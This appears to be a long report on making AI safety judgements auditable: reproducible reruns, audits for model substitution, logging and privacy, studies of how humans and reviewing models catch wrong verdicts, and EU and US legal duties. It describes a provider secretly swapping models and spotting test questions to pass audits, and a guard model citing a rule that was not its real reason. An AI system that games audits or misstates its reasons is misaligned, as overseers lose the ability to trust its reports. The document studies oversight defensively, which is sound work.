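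These results are a good reason to store the scores. At the kerb, "Yes" led by 1.5, far more than rounding is likely to shift. If a rerun at temperature 0 gives "No", the engineer should first suspect a different model version or a differently resized image. If the lead had been 0.02, rounding would be a plausible cause. But the 0.05 limit comes from one small model, and Qi and colleagues saw a change of 0.125, so each provider would have to measure the limit for its own model.

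Verdicts that follow a long chain of thought are harder to reproduce, because a single changed token can send the rest of the text in another direction. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, the chance of at least one change in 500 tokens would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0019)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

Most of these changes would leave the verdict alone, but the reasons in the rerun might no longer match those in the log.

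### The price of repeatable answers

A provider can make sampling repeatable and still produce varied answers. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) introduces an option to send a seed with each request to SGLang, a program for running models on servers. The same input and seed produce the same choices, so the provider only has to add the seed to its logs.

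Fixing the order of addition takes more computing time. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown from about 62% to 34%. Single operations can slow down much more, and *CoRun* (2026) measured an overhead of up to 36.2 times for matrix multiplication.

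This kind of fix slows every request in the batch. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a server processed eleven requests at once, at 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, the speed for all of them fell to 415. The paper's alternative generates text at full speed, then recalculates it in blocks of fixed size and redoes any part that does not match. Only requests that need a repeatable answer go through the second step, so the method suits an assistant that handles a few safety questions among thousands of requests for recipes and translations.

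By November 2026, at least one set-up could produce repeatable answers with little slowdown. Qi and colleagues keep the size and layout of the batch fixed for the protected request, whatever other users send. One version of their method increased response time by 0.5% to 0.8% compared with ordinary batching in PyTorch, a common software library. Speed is therefore no longer a strong reason to refuse repeatable answers for safety judgements, although a provider would have to adapt its servers.

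Anyone relying on a server's repeatable mode to reconstruct a decision would also have to test it. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a system deterministic if the same prompt and sampling state always give bit-for-bit identical scores on a fixed model and set-up. They tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used server program. Most configurations passed with Llama3.1-8B, but all of them failed with Gemma3-4B, where one vLLM configuration matched in only 193 of 296 batch comparisons. They then built a server with a formal proof that it meets their definition. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons and generated text faster than vLLM's repeatable mode, but more slowly than the ordinary modes.

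These guarantees hold only for a fixed set-up. A new chip or software update can change the rounding again, so exact reruns two years after an accident might require the provider to keep an old machine. The measurements also come from text prompts, so they do not cover the part of a VLM that processes images.

Even without an exact rerun, an investigator can repeat the question many times to see how the model tends to respond. Exact reruns are most valuable for checking the log. If rerunning the recorded model version with the stored image and settings reproduces the stored scores to the last digit, the log is very probably right about which model answered.

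### Which model answered?

The log may name the wrong model through no fault of the provider, because many companies reach a model through another company's server and know only the name they asked for. A name such as "latest" can mean different weights from one month to the next, so the provider should request a fixed version and log the identifier that comes back. Even then, the provider has to trust that the seller's identifier is accurate. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a seller might secretly use a different model, such as a compressed copy that is cheaper to run. The seller might do this for only some requests, or detect test questions and use the real model for those.

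*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that needs only the returned text. The auditor sends 200 prompts and runs the advertised model on their own machine to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

score = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise) / standard deviation of the surprise

Honest sellers use different temperatures and hidden instructions, which shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore picks the temperature at which the scores centre on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3, as another model's answers tend to. The seller fails if this count is higher than honest settings would produce.

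On 26 honest services, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model answered one request in ten, the test detected the substitution with a probability of at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type. It never detected the substitution in one of the other three, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model. An audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes a few minutes of computing.

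The test is cheap enough to repeat every week, but it would not settle the kerb case. Auditors need the advertised model's weights, so they cannot use the test on closed models. It also works on a batch of answers and cannot show which model gave one particular "yes".

Remote attestation could provide evidence of which software and weights produced an answer. A processor with a built-in secret key hashes the software and weights it has loaded, then signs this hash together with hashes of the request and the answer. Anyone can check the signature against the chip maker's public key, but they have to trust the chip maker and trust that nobody has extracted the secret key. A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need for this trust by proving mathematically that weights with a known hash produce the given output from the given input, without revealing the weights. For large models, however, producing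 such a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer.

Either proof identifies only the weights. The audit trail must also contain the same hash with the safety test results, to show that the model used at the kerb was the one that passed.

### Storage, privacy and secrets

Storage is hardly an obstacle for text. If the written part of a record takes 4 kilobytes and the photograph takes 2 megabytes, a million questions a day produce 4 gigabytes of text and 2 terabytes of photographs. Keeping the photographs for 90 days takes 180 terabytes.

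Video is much larger. A car with eight cameras, each producing 5 megabits of compressed video per second, generates 18 gigabytes an hour. A thousand such cars driving eight hours a day would produce 144 terabytes daily. These rates are assumptions, and real systems vary widely. A driving company can instead hold only the last minute of video, about 300 megabytes, and save it permanently when the car brakes hard or hits something. It would then have no video of the car passing within a hand's width of a cyclist without braking. Compression also changes the pixels slightly, so the saved video is not exactly what the model received.

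The photographs show passers-by who never agreed to be photographed, and the records together reveal where a person with poor sight walks each day. To protect privacy, Ojewale and colleagues prefer to record data about a request rather than its content, and their library logs hashes of requests and answers. These records are not enough to reconstruct a safety judgement, because a hash can confirm that a photograph is the right one but cannot be used to recover it. Hashes of short texts do not even protect privacy, because anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and compare the results with the logged hashes.

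The provider could leave the resized photograph on the user's phone and keep only its hash. After an accident, the user could hand over the photograph and use the hash to prove that it was the one the model received. This keeps passers-by out of a large central archive, but the evidence is lost if the accident destroys the phone.

Photographs can be deleted even when the log is append-only, provided they are stored outside the log's hash chain and only their hashes are inside it. Deleting a photograph then leaves the chain intact, and the log records the deletion as a new event. Ojewale and colleagues also want the log to record who looks at it, since records of how often a nurse overrides a model could easily be used to monitor the nurse.

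Companies may refuse to share prompts, training data or filter rules because these are trade secrets. In the scheme from Ojewale and colleagues, a company can instead publish a signed pointer containing the location of an entry, the model version and hashes of the files involved. If a court later orders the company to produce its hidden instructions, anyone can check whether they match the hash from the day of the accident.

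How long records should be kept depends on how long harm takes to be noticed. A pedestrian hit by a car knows immediately, so keeping records for 30 days may be enough if a complaint stops their deletion. In the hospital case, the patient safety office noticed the late follow-ups only several months after the rollout. By then, a 30-day rule would have erased most of the drafts the reviewers needed.

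## Do explanations and records help reviewers catch wrong verdicts?

A hospital that keeps every draft note still needs someone to notice which ones are wrong. Reviewers may be nurses, content moderators or a second model, and they usually see the verdict with reasons, a heat map or part of the log. This material could help them spot errors, or it could make every verdict more convincing, including wrong ones.

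### Seeing better or rejecting more

A reviewer can approve a wrong verdict or reject a right one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the ability to tell the two apart from a general readiness to reject. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. Here the signal is a wrong verdict, whether a false "safe" or a false "unsafe". The hit rate is the share of wrong verdicts that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right verdicts that the reviewer rejects. Then:

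sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer does no better than guessing. The reviewer rejects readily if c is negative and approves readily if it is positive.

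Suppose three reviewers each check the same 1,000 verdicts, of which 100 are wrong (all the numbers are invented).

| Reviewer | Wrong verdicts rejected | Right verdicts rejected | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 800 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Ben | 50 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 905 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Clara | 80 of 100 | 72 of 900 | 908 | 2.25 | 0.28 |

Ben and Clara are both about 91% accurate, but only Clara is better than Anna at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Ben is more accurate than Anna because he approves more verdicts, and most verdicts are right. He also misses 50 wrong verdicts, while Anna misses 20. Someone who approved all 1,000 verdicts without looking would get 900 right, which is also more accurate than Anna.

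### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of whether explanations protect people from a faulty model. In the study, 457 US clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and answered questions about three possible causes. Without a model, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw three cases with a fairly accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one, and about half the clinicians also saw heat maps as explanations. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

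| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who understood the maps had good reason to distrust the verdict. Yet the maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped moderately or not at all.

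Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures probably overstate the danger from a good product, because the researchers deliberately built trust with the first ten suggestions and then made 30% of the rest wrong.

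Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult a version of ChatGPT with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult an error-free version.

People may behave differently in a clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations, where physicians' notes looked much the same with and without a chatbot's assistance. This is evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but it does not show whether they would have caught an error.

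### Radiologists with step-by-step reasons

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, April 2026) found a clear benefit from explanations in a trial where 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others were given a brief answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons, all generated by GPT-4, an older model. Step-by-step reasons raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone and by 7.2 over the brief answer. The ranked list did not significantly improve accuracy over working alone.

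Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model (or as its top choice, when it gave a ranked list) only partly support this.

| Model's diagnosis and explanation | Brief answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |
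| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons rejected far more wrong diagnoses than those who saw the ranked list, but no more than those who saw the brief answer. They also accepted 94% of the right diagnoses that came with wrong reasons, which would be unlikely if they were checking the reasons. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote step by step and 75% when it gave the brief answer. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got consistently right or consistently wrong across formats, the reasons had no significant effect. The cells of the table cover different cases, so the comparison is inconclusive, but part of the benefit probably came from better advice and radiologists' greater willingness to follow it.

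Some studies cannot detect this difference. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped, but it included only cases where the advice was correct, so a participant who accepted all the advice would have done very well.

### More agreement, same sensitivity

In a November 2026 experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1, which was right for exactly 75% of them. Some participants also saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, and some saw written explanations. The d′ and c values below are for the participants and are calculated from the published rates.

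| Display | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 44% | 32% | 61.8% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Separate conclusions added | 36% | 28% | 63.1% | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Explanation added | 40% | 28% | 63.9% | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Both added | 35% | 23% | 66.9% | 0.38 | 0.56 |

With both additions, accuracy rose by about five points, but participants caught fewer of the model's errors. Like Ben, they mostly became more willing to approve. The small differences in d′ are not evidence of better judgement, and in their own tests Mishra and colleagues found no improvement in how well participants told right advice from wrong.

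Showing participants the two separate conclusions made a difference only when the conclusions agreed. In those cases, participants who saw them rejected 25.0% of wrong advice, while those who did not rejected 37.5%. The advice was no more likely to be right when the conclusions agreed, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the model was equally accurate whether or not its conclusions matched. Both conclusions also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

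The participants were not professionals, and pricing a used car is very different from judging safety. The result still matters for a decomposed check like the one for the crossing assistant, because a reviewer may mistake ten green ticks from one VLM for ten independent confirmations.

### Warnings and independent answers

A warning about reliability seems more promising than another argument for the verdict. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each piece of advice, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% interval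 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure, and when half the advice is wrong, general distrust also raises scores.

Reviewers can also answer part of the question themselves. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two best answers helped them when the model was right and made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. Giving people smaller parts of the question to answer, without showing them the model's answers, did not produce this imbalance.

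In a study of fact-checking, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people relied too much on the model's judgement when they also saw its evidence and reasoning, or its confidence. Showing two opposing judgements seemed to reduce this overreliance. Search results alone neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored them.

### Four hundred cases a day

Spitzer and colleagues set no upper time limit, but many reviewers have to work quickly. The study's step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words and its brief answers 63. At 240 words a minute, the extra text takes about 31 seconds to read per case, or three and a half hours over 400 cases. A moderator with that workload will skim, and skimming encourages shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

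Airport security researchers have studied the effects of volume for much longer. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which screeners under high workload began to miss more prohibited items after ten minutes at the X-ray machine. The EU limits each stint to 20 minutes, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over time. People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which is a problem for anyone reviewing a model that is wrong once in a thousand cases.

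A reviewer who notices an error may still not feel able to act on it. The EU data protection supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) points out that operators may fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it advises deployers to treat the system as if it made the decisions itself. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) likewise holds deployers responsible for giving reviewers enough time and authority, without which reviewers mainly serve as people to blame.

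### Models that review models

A second model can read every word of the log without tiring. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how five language models review another assistant's work. In each of 19 tasks, the assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of several requirements, such as a low price and good service, or broke exactly one. The reviewing model also saw customer reviews, including one that exposed the error if there was one, and had to accept or reject the recommendation.

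The researchers presented the recommendation with no account of the assistant's work, a four-step summary, a detailed walkthrough, or a longer walkthrough that included a claim that the assistant had double-checked the requirement that a wrong recommendation broke. In half of the tests, each customer review carried a label naming its restaurant. The tests produced 4,551 usable judgements.

The models caught over 99% of the errors, and in 98% of those cases they named the requirement the recommendation had broken. The false claim of a double-check did not stop them from catching errors. But three of the models rejected correct work much more often as the account got longer.

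| Correct recommendations rejected | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemma-3-27B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account, reviews unlabelled | 58% | 37% | 53% |
| Longest account, reviews unlabelled | 96% | 58% | 75% |
| No account, reviews labelled | 25% | 5% | 26% |
| Longest account, reviews labelled | 65% | 30% | 54% |

Labels helped because models without them often could not match a complaint to a restaurant. This was the stated reason for about 60% of false alarms without labels and for none with them. Even with labels, the three models rejected more correct work when the account was longer, often because no customer review confirmed a requirement. Two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, showed a much smaller increase (from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% without labels). Both come from Anthropic, so the study can't show why they were steadier.

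Chen and colleagues describe the change as a shift in criterion. Across all five models, without labels, accuracy fell from 80% with no account to 70% with the detailed one, while the criterion c moved from −0.94 to −1.59 and sensitivity, d′, rose from 2.42 to 2.66. A single miss can change d′ considerably because the hit rates are so close to 100%. Of about 285 wrong recommendations in each condition, the models missed four with no account and none with the detailed one. If they had missed one with the detailed account, d′ would have been about 2.3 instead of 2.66. The study therefore shows that false alarms rose and misses did not, but it can't rule out a moderate loss of sensitivity.

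The evidence against each wrong recommendation was also always visible. A reviewing model that receives only the crossing assistant's text, not the photograph, lacks that evidence, and a confident account might fool it. Chen and colleagues leave the study of hidden errors to later work.

Among 500 wrong and 500 right recommendations, the detailed account would prevent seven misses but cause 105 more false alarms, so it would be worth using only if a miss did more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is easily true of a missed heart attack but not of a bad restaurant recommendation. People who have to recheck 300 good restaurant recommendations may also stop taking the reviewing model seriously. The model's confidence would not help them choose which to recheck, at least with Qwen3-Next-80B, whose confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and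 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

### What a review screen should show

Suppose a site manager has to decide whether to approve a model's report that a scaffold has no missing guard rails. The screen should open with the photographs, each labelled with its location and the question to check, such as "North side, level 3: is the rail complete?" The manager would answer a few of these questions before seeing the model's answers. The system log would supply a list of photographs the model failed to open.

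The manager would see the verdict next, with a warning if a separately developed model disagreed or if similar photographs had caused errors in tests. The model's reasons would stay hidden until the manager asked for them. A reviewing model should likewise receive the labelled evidence and a short summary, while the full decision record stays available for investigators.

Reviewers also need reasons in a fixed format to compare cases fairly. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked five models to explain identical decisions about people whose descriptions differed only in details such as a name that suggested their race or gender. The paired explanations differed by 30 words on average. The main test counts differences in either direction, so it does not show that one group consistently got worse explanations, but a reviewer could mistake a longer explanation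 for a stronger case.

Asking people to judge before they see the verdict can make the verdict less helpful to them. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians more when they came before the physicians had formed their own ideas. A deployer therefore can't assume that a screen that asks for the reviewer's judgement first is better than its current one, and should test it on its own reviewers.

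### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

Airports already run such tests during ordinary work. Their X-ray machines occasionally add the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, record whether the screener reports it, and immediately display a message that it was a test. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who did well on them were also more likely to catch people carrying real prohibited items in covert tests.

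Individual scores need a lot of seeds, because some seeds are harder than others. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 seeds per person gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. Making the test k times as long changes the reliability r to:

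new reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Reaching 0.8 therefore takes about 170 seeds, and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for someone's job. A nurse who reviews 400 triage labels a day, eight of them seeds, would reach 100 seeds in 13 working days and 390 in about ten weeks.

A hospital could make seeds from old cases with known outcomes by attaching a wrong label and equally fluent reasons. The software must stop a seeded label from affecting a real patient's care. The seeds must also look ordinary, since screeners at another airport thought that about a third of the test images looked unrealistic. The hospital also needs cases with labels it knows are right. The airport tests record only hits, so a screener who reported every bag would get a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution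 When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly argues that tests of AI use should measure whether people leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch errors.

The hospital could then randomly assign nurses to a screen that shows the model's reasons or one that hides them, and pool the results for each screen. In an invented example, nurses who don't see the reasons reject 70% of wrong labels and 20% of right ones, while nurses who do see them reject 55% and 11%. If a tenth of all labels are wrong, showing the reasons raises accuracy from 79% to 86%. But the nurses are no better at telling wrong labels from right ones (d′ stays at about 1.4). They are more reluctant to reject any label (c rises from 0.16 to 0.55), so they miss 45% of wrong labels instead of 30%. If those labels include "routine" for a patient who is bleeding internally, the hospital should keep the reasons hidden despite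 the higher accuracy.

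## Which explanations and records does the law require?

A hospital that hides a model's reasons from its nurses may still have to explain a decision to a patient and keep logs for a regulator. Several laws impose such duties whether or not a model's judgement has hurt anyone, while duties to report an accident or pay for it arise only after it happens.

### New dates for the EU's AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside safety assessment under a law listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. It can also be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, such as hiring or credit scoring.

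These duties were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in Annex I products, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation's recitals give late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states as reasons.

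Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If a company puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once someone significantly changes its design after that date. A private clinic could buy a triage model in November 2027 and use the same version for years without any of these duties. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

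### Logs, instructions and overseers

Article 12 covers logs, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* gives its wording with the new dates. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. These records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The article lists minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd. Those logs must contain the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

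For a triage model, the Act requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" but doesn't specify any fields the log must contain. A vendor could leave out the image, the model version, the sampling settings and the scores, and argue that its log still complied. That argument would be weak for omitting the version, since nobody can monitor a changing system without knowing which version was running, but stronger for omitting the scores.

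activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26* require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The period must be longer if the system's purpose calls for it, though other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different one. Six months might be too short for the hospital whose safety office noticed late follow-ups only several months after the rollout.

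The words "under their control" matter when another company runs the model on its own servers. In that case, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with that company about information and technical access. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty subject to fines.

Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, a system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state its accuracy, its limits and the foreseeable circumstances in which it may create risks. They must also describe its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose model lacks this ability could therefore argue that it has nothing to describe, but it would still have to make the output interpretable. Günther and colleagues say Explanation Cards are one way to meet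 these duties.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight. Overseers must be enabled, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since planted errors misled even physicians trained in AI. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires deployers to measure how many wrong verdicts the overseers catch.

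### Who can ask for an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

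Article 86 excludes the second of Annex III's eight points, critical infrastructure. That point covers safety components used in running road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. Many other safety judgements are not in Annex III.

| Safety judgement | Place in the AI Act | Logging and oversight duties | Right under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
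| Ranking patients in an emergency department | Annex III, point 5 | From 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Controlling traffic lights | Annex III, point 2 | From 2 December 2027 | No |
| Reading a scan with software that needs outside assessment as a medical device | Annex I, Section A | From 2 August 2028 | No, unless it is also emergency triage |
| Planning a car's path | Annex I, Section B | Only through vehicle law | No |
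| Clearing a factory robot to move | Annex I, Section B | Only through machinery law | No |
| Inspecting a scaffold, detecting a gun on camera, moderating posts | Usually on neither list | None | No |

The Act therefore gives a stronger right to someone refused a bank loan than to a pedestrian who steps out because a traffic model turned the signal green too early. Even if the right covered critical infrastructure, it would not suit many accidents, because it belongs to a person who is "subject to a decision". A worker who falls from a scaffold that a model had passed as safe was not the subject of any decision. A provider can also argue that an Annex III system isn't high-risk because it does only narrow or preparatory work. Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, noted that the Commission's guidance on classifying high-risk systems was still a draft in August 2026.

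It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives its start date as 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone it. But the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk applies only from 2 December 2027, and systems already on the market are exempt. Article 86 therefore seems to apply to almost nothing until then, although a court could disagree.

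*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, insists that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right to explanation will have limited practical impact, partly because it covers only high-risk systems and partly because an older right in data protection law overshadows it. The Act's standard fines for deployers do not cover Article 86, so the penalty for ignoring a request will depend largely on national law.

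### Vehicles, medical devices and machines

Almost none of the duties described above apply directly to cars. The Act lists motor vehicles in Section B of Annex I and leaves the detailed rules for them to vehicle law. Articles 102 to 110 amend several of the product laws in that section so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under them. These articles have applied since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

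Medical devices are in Section A, so the Act's duties will apply to high-risk devices alongside device law. The details may change, because by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law and similar laws already give equal protection and which of the Act's duties it will limit as a result.

The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, which takes most factory robots out of Articles 12 to 14. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, partly fills the gap. As adopted in 2023, it requires machines with "self-evolving" behaviour to record data on how their safety software makes safety-related decisions. The data must be kept for one year so that authorities can check whether the machine complies. This is closer to a record of the judgement itself than anything in Article 12. However, a manufacturer may argue that a model that stops learning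 before it is sold is not "self-evolving". The rule also gives an injured worker no right to see the data.

### The refused phone contract

The older right is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. Under Article 15, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

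The EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this means in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her, by automated means, as a poor credit risk. On 27 February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

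Suppose a ride-hailing company uses a VLM to review dashcam video, and the system automatically suspends a driver for using a phone at the wheel. The driver says he was holding a sandwich. Under the ruling, the company would have to explain which of his data the system used and what principles it applied to reach the result. The model's stated reason, "The driver is looking at a phone", is not enough to establish those principles. The company could edit the object out of the video, run the model again and report whether the verdict changes. This tested counterfactual would fit the Court's suggestion well.

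The ruling's word "actually" brings it closer to requiring faithfulness than any other rule discussed here, since an invented but convincing account would not satisfy it. However, the Court asked for the procedure and principles, which can be much more general than the calculation that produced one verdict.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrets. The Court held that a company can't withhold information just by calling it secret, and that national law can't exclude access as a general rule whenever trade secrets are at stake. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The provider of a closed model could therefore have to show a judge material that the driver never receives.

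Human review can remove the right, because a suspension is no longer solely automated if a manager watches the video and makes a genuine decision. Review by a manager who approves everything does not count. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where lenders relied on it heavily. Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in this respect, because it covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output even when a person takes them. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

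### Removed posts

When a platform removes a post, the relevant law is the Digital Services Act, whose general rules have applied since 17 February 2024. Under Article 17, a hosting service that restricts a user's content or account for breaking the law or its own terms must give the user a statement of reasons. The statement has to include:

- what the restriction is and how long it lasts
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
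- whether the service used automated means to find the content or to decide on it
- the law or contract term that the content broke, and why
- how the user can contest the decision

A guard model that cites the broken rule and the offending words could supply much of this. But nothing in the list requires the cited rule to have caused the verdict. If the guard removed a post because of one word and then cited a different rule that the post did break, the statement could be legally sufficient even though it misstates why the guard removed the post. This would do little harm to the user, who can still dispute whether the post broke the rule.

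The platform must give the user the statement of reasons no later than the date of the restriction, so it cannot wait for a complaint before generating the reasons. Larger platforms must also have an internal complaints system, and they may not decide complaints solely by automated means.

The duty is much weaker when the guard mistakes a threat for harmless text. If it labels "I know which bus your daughter takes" as harmless, the platform restricts nothing and owes no statement of reasons. The platform must tell the person who reported the threat what it decided and how to contest the decision, but Article 17 does not entitle them to the reasons for leaving the message online.

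### The FDA's test of independent review

Under US law, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software depends partly on whether the software explains its recommendations. Since 2016, decision-support software has not counted as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

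The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. For the fourth, it recommends that the developer describe the software's logic in plain language, along with the data behind it and the validation results. It also recommends that clinicians be able to see the patient information a recommendation is based on. If a decision is urgent, the FDA considers that the clinician may not have time to review the recommendation independently. The FDA is now more lenient than in its 2022 guidance about software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate.

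A model that marks scans as urgent fails the first condition, even if its results come with a good explanation. A model that sorts patients' messages for a nurse could meet the first three conditions but might fail the fourth in an emergency. Software that fails a condition counts as a device, which the FDA can still authorise based on tests, even if nobody can explain its results.

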